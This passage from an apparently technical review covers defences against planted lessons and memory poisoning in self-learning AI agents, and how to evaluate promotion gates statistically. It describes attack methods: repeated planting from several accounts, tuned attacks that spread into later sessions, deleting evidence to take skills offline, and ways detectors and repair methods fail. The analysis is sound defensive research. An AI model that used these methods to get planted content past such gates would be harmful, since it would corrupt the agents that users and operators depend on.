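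Releasing an active lesson to a few randomly chosen users first limits the damage from problems that appear quickly. If 50 of 1,000 agents receive a lesson and start contacting an unfamiliar server, the operator can stop the release before the other 950 do the same. But a lesson that matters only in a rare situation may reach everyone before it causes visible harm. Staged release also delays useful security fixes for most users.

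Chalef and colleagues describe a commercial service, Zep Agent Skills, that adopts skills early and restricts them afterwards. One verified success can support a provisional skill, but the skill can't keep identifiers from its source and applies only to the tools and environments in the evidence. Search ranks it below skills with more support. Its trust value is the lower end of a 95% interval for its success rate. After $n$ successes and no failures, this is

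$$\frac{n}{n+3.84}$$

so three successes out of three give only 0.44, while ten out of ten give 0.72. This makes a few good results count for little but, like MemGuard's scores, it can't expose a harmful step inside a useful skill. The service also calls a skill "corroborated" after two separate attempts at a task, even if one person made both.

In Louck's origin-bound design, an agent can use a lesson when giving advice before it can use that lesson to justify an action. This protects against wrongful payments and deletions, but it removes much of the value of a lesson meant to let the agent act without asking.

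Human review makes sense for the lessons that could do the most harm. Zep lets an operator require a person's approval for any skill that uses selected tools, and an automated credential can't give that approval. A person must also decide whether to share a skill with another group of agents, which then applies its own admission rules. But if each lesson has a 3.9% chance of being planted, a reviewer would see about 25 genuine lessons for every planted one, and might well get used to approving whatever comes in. Reviewers also need to see the supporting records and who supplied them.

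Expiry dates limit how long an undetected mistake lasts and remove lessons that are no longer true. They are less useful if the system renews whatever agents use often. Lin and colleagues warn that keeping memories by frequency or recency of access may preserve hostile entries and discard legitimate ones. A rarely needed fix might expire, while a planted lesson about package installation would be renewed every day. Renewal should therefore depend on a new test or on evidence from sessions that didn't use the lesson.

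### Why deleting a bad lesson isn't enough

Some planted lessons will get through all of this, and deleting them afterward may repair very little of the damage. When Shang and colleagues removed the skills that had lowered an agent's performance, the agent recovered only 17% of what it had lost. The system had written later skills while the bad ones were in the model's context, and those later skills contained some of the same faulty reasoning. Lin and colleagues report that also removing all the skills derived from the bad ones recovered more of the loss, but not all of it. These skills were defective rather than planted, but a planted skill would presumably spread in the same way.

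Shang and colleagues call the contamination "structurally irreversible", which seems too strong. Part of their argument is that existing skill libraries don't record which skills the model could see when it wrote a new one. A system that did record this could find the skills descended from a contaminated one.

Tracing which lessons came from a bad record might flag too many of them. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that treats everything the model could see as a source of what it wrote. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories if the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% if it had summarised four turns at a time. The system's score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. Writing lessons from small batches therefore makes repair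 much less damaging, although a system that looks for recurring patterns has to compare many records at some point.

### Tracing a lesson to its records

To repair a pool, the operator must know which records support each version of a lesson and which runs used it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for every run, listing the skill versions that were available to the agent, those it selected and those it activated. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes a system that takes such facts from the software's log and removes from a model's summary any skill call that isn't in the log. Such records help the operator trace where a skill was used, but they can't show which skill caused an outcome.

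Zep links each part of a skill to the events that support it and keeps every earlier version. When a person deletes a record, Zep immediately withdraws every skill that cites it and then schedules a repair, which prevents agents from using a suspect skill while the repair is pending. But deleting one record apparently takes a skill offline even if four others still support it. If contributors could delete their own sessions, an attacker might supply good evidence for a popular skill and then delete it to take the skill offline for everyone.

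The withdrawal rule may also miss skills that derive indirectly from a deleted record. Agents that follow a planted skill produce new sessions, and a later skill can cite those sessions without citing the original record. Zep logs which skill version each run used, so it could trace this chain, but Chalef and colleagues describe withdrawal only for skills that cite the deleted record. They work for the company that makes the service, and their experiments test whether skills help agents, not whether deletion works or the service resists attack.

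### Removing what depended on a bad record

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to repair a system without throwing away unrelated work. Their method starts after someone has identified the faulty memories:

1. It builds a graph of what the agent read, concluded, did and stored.
2. It follows recorded dependencies from each faulty memory. An event isn't suspect merely because it happened later.
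3. It keeps anything that also has support from an unaffected source.
4. It deletes the faulty memories and quarantines derived memories that have lost their support.
5. It repeats only the affected steps needed for a correct answer.

In 150 constructed cases, the method produced a correct answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model decided what to repair. It kept all the good memories and made 41.8% fewer model calls. But the fault came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. One likely reason is that the method quarantines a derived memory only if it contains a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier, so a reworded general rule could stay active.

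This method is also vulnerable to planted repetition, because it treats one unaffected source as sufficient support and accepts any memory that nobody has diagnosed as faulty. If an attacker planted three reports and the operator found only one, the other two could keep the lesson in use. After finding one planted report, the operator should suspend every report from the same cluster or original source, then check whether the lesson still has enough support.

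### Forgetting as repair

Often the operator suspects a problem but doesn't know which memories are causing it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DREAM for this case. DREAM adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding and scores how stable the memory remains. Memories with unusually low scores gradually lose weight in retrieval, while stable and useful ones regain it. Reducing a memory's weight is easier to reverse than deleting the memory, so a wrongly suspected memory can recover.

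On an agent that works with health records, DREAM cut the success rate of a backdoor attack from 100% to 2.14%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 70.83% to 85.03%. Its protection was less complete in some other tests. When an attacker planted memories through ordinary queries to a question-answering agent, DREAM cut the attack's success rate from 90.8% to 12%.

It is unclear why DREAM works as well as it does. It adds three scores together, but it calculates the third from the first, so the third contains no new information. Yet when Liu and colleagues removed the third score, leaving the first two, planted memories got through retrieval 81.82% of the time. With only the first score they got through 3.74% of the time, and with only the second, 2.14%. Two scores that each work alone shouldn't fail so badly together, which suggests that the result is sensitive to DREAM's settings.

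The method also assumes that poisoned memories are a small minority and have unusual embeddings, but a plainly worded false lesson may not have an unusual embedding. If the false lesson comes with good advice, the usefulness of that advice could help it regain weight.

### Retesting and effects outside the system

Removing an entry from the store doesn't prove that its influence is gone, so the operator also needs to test the repair. Lin and colleagues describe AfterDeleteBench, which compares a system that saw and then deleted an item with a matched system that never saw it. An operator could do the same with a planted lesson by rebuilding a copy of the lessons without the bad records, then running the repaired and rebuilt versions on the tasks the lesson affected and on ordinary work. The two versions should behave alike on both kinds of task. The operator should test again after the next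 few updates, because a summary that survived the deletion can bring the lesson back.

Restoring an old snapshot is simpler when the operator knows the date of the first bad record, but it discards good lessons learned since then. It can also bring back items that people have since deleted, so the operator has to repeat those deletions. A lesson trained into a model's weights has no entry to withdraw, so the operator would have to return to a saved model and repeat the training without the bad records. This is a good reason to require more evidence before training on a pattern than before writing it in a file.

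None of these methods reverses what agents have already done outside the system. If an agent following a planted lesson sent a password to a stranger, someone has to change the password. If agents installed packages from an attacker's registry, the operator has to find the affected machines, which is possible only if the runs recorded which lesson they followed.

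## Evaluating a defence against planted patterns

An operator who combines these checks into a promotion gate still has to test whether the gate does more good than harm. That takes at least five measures, because a gate can score well on one and still be useless.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted lessons adopted | Share of planted patterns that become lessons | Genuine lessons lost, and how much harm each planted one does |
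| Genuine lessons rejected | Share of genuine patterns that never become lessons | How useful the lost lessons were |
| Utility retained | Task score under attack with the defence, divided by the normal score | Harmful steps that leave the score unchanged |
| Cost | Extra computation, reviewers' time and requests for approval | Whether an attacker can raise the cost by sending more patterns |
| Delay | Time from the first honest report to adoption | Lessons that never arrive, if the average leaves them out |

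In Karunanidhi's test of false memories, for example, utility retained was about 35%.

If a gate can hold patterns for more evidence, its evaluation needs a deadline. Otherwise the gate could hold every difficult pattern forever and never record a rejection. With a 90-day deadline, a genuine pattern still on hold on day 90 should count as rejected.

### A gate that rejects everything

Papers on defences usually report the attack success rate first, which is the share of attacks that have their intended effect. A gate that refused every update would score almost perfectly on this measure. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) included such a gate as a control in its benchmark of 1,227 cases. In each case, an agent starts with some background facts, receives content from an attacker, and is later asked a question whose answer the planted content could corrupt.

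The control was tested by moving a fact that the question depended on out of the background and into a later, legitimate update. The gate blocked every attack and every legitimate update. The agent gave the attacker's answer only 3.70% of the time, presumably by coincidence, but gave the correct answer only 2.20% of the time.

The benchmark's main results couldn't have revealed this problem because, in the runs without an attack, the agent stores the background facts and receives no updates. The most effective defence combined two filters on new memories with a lower ranking for less trusted sources. It cut corrupted answers from 62.55% to 10.7% and barely changed accuracy without an attack (94.40% before, 93.77% after). But both filters admit background facts automatically, so those runs never tested them on genuine items. The defence might reject a few genuine updates or nearly all of them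 and still score 93.77%.

When a defence had an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues set it to keep 85% of clean memories in a separate calibration set. If the same rate applied to lessons, the system would lose 15% of its genuine ones.

A badly chosen filter can lower accuracy and also make attacks more likely to succeed. One filter that rejected improbable text reduced accuracy to 61.28% when there was no attack. The simplest attacks, which plant a single false record, succeeded 50.49% of the time with this filter and 45.37% with no defence. The filter may have removed honest memories that would have competed with the planted ones.

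A gate that rejected every lesson would also get a perfect score on MemForm, Pan and colleagues' benchmark of ways to corrupt how memories form. They count only the questions that an agent answers correctly both with a clean memory and with no memory. This makes sense for their purpose, because it excludes mistakes that the agent would have made anyway. But an agent whose gate rejected every lesson would have no memory, so it would answer all of these questions correctly. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows whether an agent keeps behaving well, not whether it learns anything new from memory.

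An average across attacks can also mislead an operator who is worried about one kind, such as planted sessions. On one model, A-MemGuard, the defence that compares related memories, lowered average attack success on MemForm from 58.8% to 50.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from attacks that changed the order in which the system merged authentic experiences, where attack success fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. Attack success fell only from 66.2% to 63.9% with fabricated records, and it rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%, when the attack changed which authentic experiences the system kept.

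### False rejections when planting is rare

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate patterns are planted, and a gate rejects 90% of planted patterns and 10% of genuine ones. It would reject 9 planted patterns and 99 genuine ones, so a reviewer who read the rejected patterns would find 11 genuine ones for every planted one. The planted share would fall from 1% of the candidates to about 0.1% of the patterns the gate adopts.

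Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm planted lessons do. If a genuine lesson is worth one unit and a planted one does $h$ units of harm, the gate prevents $9h$ units of harm and loses 99 units of benefit, so it is worth using only when $h$ is above 11. With the harm values from the earlier worked decision, it would gain 351 units overall if $h$ were 50 and lose 54 if $h$ were 5.

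Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This gate classifies 90% of the patterns correctly, but a system with no gate would get 99% right by treating every pattern as genuine.

Dash and colleagues measured both kinds of error for four detectors of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the content an agent reads). They used cases from MPBench, their benchmark of attacks on agent memory. The last two columns below apply the detectors' error rates to the same 1,000 patterns. These figures are only an illustration, since the detectors screen text for attacks and don't decide which lessons to adopt.

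| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless examples flagged | Planted patterns stopped, of 10 | Genuine patterns stopped, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 6.8 | 10 |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 3.8 | 3 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 4.8 | 53 |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 5.2 | 446 |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 2.3 | 528 |

DataFilter flagged harmless examples more than twice as often as attacks. In the example, retraining PIGuard on memory attacks would stop about one more planted pattern and 50 more genuine ones. A test that included only attacks would miss the lost genuine patterns and show only that detection rose by more than nine percentage points.

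PromptArmor did best, flagging 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary content. Dash and colleagues put repeated claims in the recognisable group but give no separate detection rate for them. Their test cases range from blunt commands to claims that blend into the surrounding text, so the group's average may not apply to a carefully reworded pattern.

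### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

Most of what a gate examines will be legitimate, so an evaluation should also include runs with no attacker. In the single-author preprint *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the downsides of four memory defences without an attacker. The test used five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversational memory. Each run covered 750 turns and 255 questions, and Bhowmik repeated every run three times.

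Two of the defences never blocked anything. One looked for common attack phrases. The other checked where each turn came from, but it could not have blocked anything because the conversations contained no record of origin and the software treated every turn as the user's. The results therefore do not show how this second defence would treat honest material from outside sources.

The third defence used a language model to screen each turn before the agent stored anything from it, and blocked 0.4% of turns. The fourth used a model to judge each memory the agent retrieved, and dropped 2.2% of them. Each question drew on ten memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one.

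None of this was visible in accuracy, which changed by +0.6 points with the fourth defence (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8). Bhowmik also had an outside annotator examine 50 of the dropped memories, and the contents justified dropping only two. Another 26 contained something relevant to the question, but only three of those drops turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The agent could often answer without the missing memory. A gate that rejected useful lessons might look just as harmless on a short test, so an evaluator should count the rejected lessons directly.

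The defences added little computation. Screening turns added 1.5% to the text the models processed, judging retrieved memories added 3.0%, and using all four defences added 4.5%. A gate that requires people to approve lessons would add more overhead, but these experiments involved no human review.

The study also shows how easily an evaluator can mistake noise for an effect. Accuracy on one conversation was nine points higher with the check of origins than without it, even though the check never blocked a turn, because the agent stored slightly different memories on each run. Screening turns appeared to raise accuracy by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit because blocking even one turn changes the memories the agent writes afterwards.

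An earlier version of the paper reported that judging retrieved memories lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. However, the defended and undefended agents had used different models, and a new comparison showed that this difference accounted for 2.9 of those points. An evaluator should therefore use the same model throughout. Including a dummy gate that accepts everything would also help, because any change in its results must be noise.

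### Effects that appear in later sessions

A planted pattern may have little effect in the session where it arrives and a much larger effect later. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed one planted observation through sequences of tasks in five memory systems. The observation came from a tool that the agent used during an ordinary task. The agent then continued with other tasks and updated its memory after each one, while the attacker did nothing more.

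The evaluation included ordinary attacks and attacks tuned to each memory system by trial and error in a separate environment. The table shows how often each attack worked in the session where its content arrived, and the share of later tasks it affected.

| Memory system | Same session, ordinary attack | Same session, tuned attack | Later tasks, ordinary attack | Later tasks, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
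| A-MEM | 25.3% | 19.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 25.8% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 24.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

In three of the systems, tuning made the attack less successful in its own session but more successful afterwards. An evaluator who stopped after the first session would have concluded that the tuned attack on Mem0 was less than half as effective as the ordinary one, although it affected more than twice as many later tasks.

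Agents also spread the planted content by writing it into new memories. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained planted content included one of these later copies under ordinary attacks, and 37% to 63% did under tuned attacks. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such memories may make an instruction look like an established requirement. This effect would resemble planted repetition even though the attacker supplied the content only once.

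The size of the existing memory also affected the results. In one set of tests, each agent first accumulated about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. The attack then affected no later tasks in Letta, which had done worst on the tuned attack, but still affected 5.3% of them in Memora. Results from a nearly empty memory may therefore be a poor guide to how a system performs after months of use, and may even rank the systems in the wrong order.

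### Which benchmarks include matched patterns

A benchmark for distinguishing genuine recurring patterns from planted ones should contain both kinds, with similar numbers of reports from similarly varied tasks and contributors. If each genuine lesson in a test appeared once and each planted one appeared three times, a gate could get a perfect score by rejecting anything that recurred. In actual use, that gate would reject the best-supported genuine lessons.

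| Benchmark | What it tests | Repeated planting | Genuine material |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPBench, by Dash and colleagues | Whether outside content enters memory and affects a later session | Three or more rewordings of a claim in one session | Harmless examples, some with legitimate facts to store |
| MemPoison, by Gao and colleagues | Planted records in three kinds of memory | Parts of one claim spread over several records | Legitimate updates, in the test of the gate that rejects everything |
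| MemForm, by Pan and colleagues | How experiences become lessons | Several fabricated records in one history | Clean histories, but no lessons that the agent needs |
| MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues | Effects on later sessions | One planted observation | Ordinary tasks, with no defence to reject anything |
| *The Price of Safety*, by Bhowmik | Cost of defences without an attack | None | Ordinary conversations, not recurring lessons |

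None of the five appears to make the matched comparison. MemForm comes closest. In its tests of fabricated evidence, the clean and poisoned histories contain the same number of records and share some authentic ones, but they could still differ in how often a pattern recurs and how varied its sources are. MPBench has 600 cases of repetition and 2,997 harmless examples, but Dash and colleagues don't describe the harmless ones as containing claims repeated as often.

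So an operator couldn't use any one of the five to estimate how many genuine recurring lessons a gate would reject while stopping planted ones.

### Building a test that matches them

The closest possible match between a true lesson and a false one uses the same reports in two test environments. Suppose three sessions report that a message server listens on port 9000. The evaluator sets up one environment where this is true and another where the server uses a different port. A gate that reads only the reports must, on average, adopt the lesson equally often in both. If a gate adopts the lesson more often where the lesson is true, it must be using other information, such as the result of checking the server.

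This won't work for every lesson, since it is hard to build a realistic environment where confirming that a file exists would be bad advice. For such lessons, the evaluator could pair a genuine pattern with a planted one of the same type and match the two on timing, variety of wording, and the number of reports, tasks and accounts.

The evaluator should also vary whether the reports come from linked accounts, independently of whether the pattern is genuine:

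| | One group of linked accounts | Several apparently separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pattern | Colleagues who met the same fault | Unrelated users who met the same fault |
| Planted pattern | An attacker with one group | An attacker who paid for several |

A gate that only counts groups will correctly accept a lesson reported by unrelated honest users and reject one planted by an attacker who controls a single group. It will wrongly reject a lesson reported by honest users who work together, because they count as one group, and accept one planted by an attacker who controls several groups. The pilot test by Chen and colleagues covered only the first two cases, where such a gate is bound to succeed. A fuller test would also include honest, unrelated users who all report the same misleading message from a package.

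A test with equal numbers of genuine and planted patterns is the easiest way to estimate the two error rates. But the evaluator then has to apply those rates to a realistic mix, as in the example with 10 planted patterns in 1,000. Otherwise, the share of rejected patterns that are planted will look much too high.

#### Attackers who know the gate

None of the five benchmarks appears to test an attacker who adapts to a particular defence. Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks to the memory system, and even that raised the share of affected later tasks by about 2 to 31 percentage points. A realistic attacker might know how many accounts the gate requires, practise on a copy of it, open accounts months in advance, and supply good sessions to build a reputation.

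The results should show how often the attacker succeeds at each budget, since a single overall rate depends on which attackers the evaluator chose. A gate that requires three groups of accounts, for example, may stop only the attackers who can't afford all three. A report that it stopped 90% of attackers might then mean only that 90% of the simulated attackers had too little money.

The evaluator should let attackers develop their methods on some patterns and then test those methods on others, without changing the gate. Some attackers should also try to make the gate reject a true lesson, such as a security warning, because checking only whether it accepts false lessons would miss this failure.

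#### Several rounds of learning

The test should run for several updates, and a clean copy of the system should go through the same number. The evaluator can then record whether the planted lesson spreads into other lessons, whether agents produce new support for it, and whether it comes back after someone deletes it.

An evaluation should vary the order of experiences between runs. When Pan and colleagues gave one model the same experiences in random orders, it kept the correct behaviour in 77.5% of cases, compared with 42.1% in the order designed to mislead it. A test with only one order could therefore make a system look much safer or more vulnerable than it usually is.

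#### Rare but true lessons

An evaluation should report results for common and rare lessons separately, because a few common lessons can hide the loss of many rare ones. Suppose a gate requires three independent reports. The third report of a fault will arrive after about three days if users report it once a day on average, but after about three months if they report it once a month. Requiring all three reports to fall within 30 days would make the wait for the rarer fault much longer.

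The average delay among adopted lessons can be misleading because it leaves out the lessons a gate never adopts. A gate that adopted common lessons in three days and never adopted rare ones would have an average delay of three days. A more informative measure is the share of all genuine lessons that the gate had adopted after 30 days and after 90, with the lessons it never adopts counted in the total.

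### Reading small samples

Many published tests of these defences are small, and a result of zero failures can look more convincing than it is. If a gate makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence in one direction, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a test of $n$ trials produces no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is the rate at which an error-free run of that length would happen only 5% of the time. For $n$ above about 20, this is approximately $3/n$. The pilot gate's 25 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%, and SENTINEL's 326 benign entries without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%.

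The pilot gate also accepted the one genuine pattern in its test. With $n = 1$, the formula gives 95%, so the gate could reject 95% of genuine patterns and still have a 5% chance of accepting the one it was tested on. In the example with 1,000 patterns, it might reject between 0 and about 940 of the 990 genuine ones. To show with 95% confidence that a gate rejects fewer than 1% of genuine patterns, an evaluator would need to test at least 299 of them and see no rejections.

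Small samples leave error rates uncertain. The detection rates from Dash and colleagues appear to come from about 300 harmless examples rather than the full 2,997. PIGuard's rate of 0.33% would then be one false alarm in 300, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. The same caution applies to audits. Bhowmik found that 2 of 50 dropped memories deserved to be dropped, and gives an exact 95% interval of 0.5% to 13.7% for the true share.

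All of these limits assume independent trials, and repeated tests can share a cause just as repeated reports can. Bhowmik's keyword screen blocked none of 2,250 turns, but these were the same 750 turns run three times. The limit for turns like these is therefore about 0.4%, not 0.13%, and probably higher because they came from only five conversations. The pilot gate's 25 planted candidates were all of one kind, so they are closer to one test repeated 25 times than to 25 different tests.

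A scenario with many variants can wrongly count as many independent pieces of evidence. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues also gave equal weight to each of the 373 families of related scenarios behind their cases. With this weighting, the rate of corrupted answers for their best defence was 9.08%, with an interval from 7.43% to 10.95% calculated by resampling whole families.

Even a carefully computed interval applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker can search for a method that works and reuse it, or keep trying. If a gate adopted 1% of planted patterns, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one adopted.
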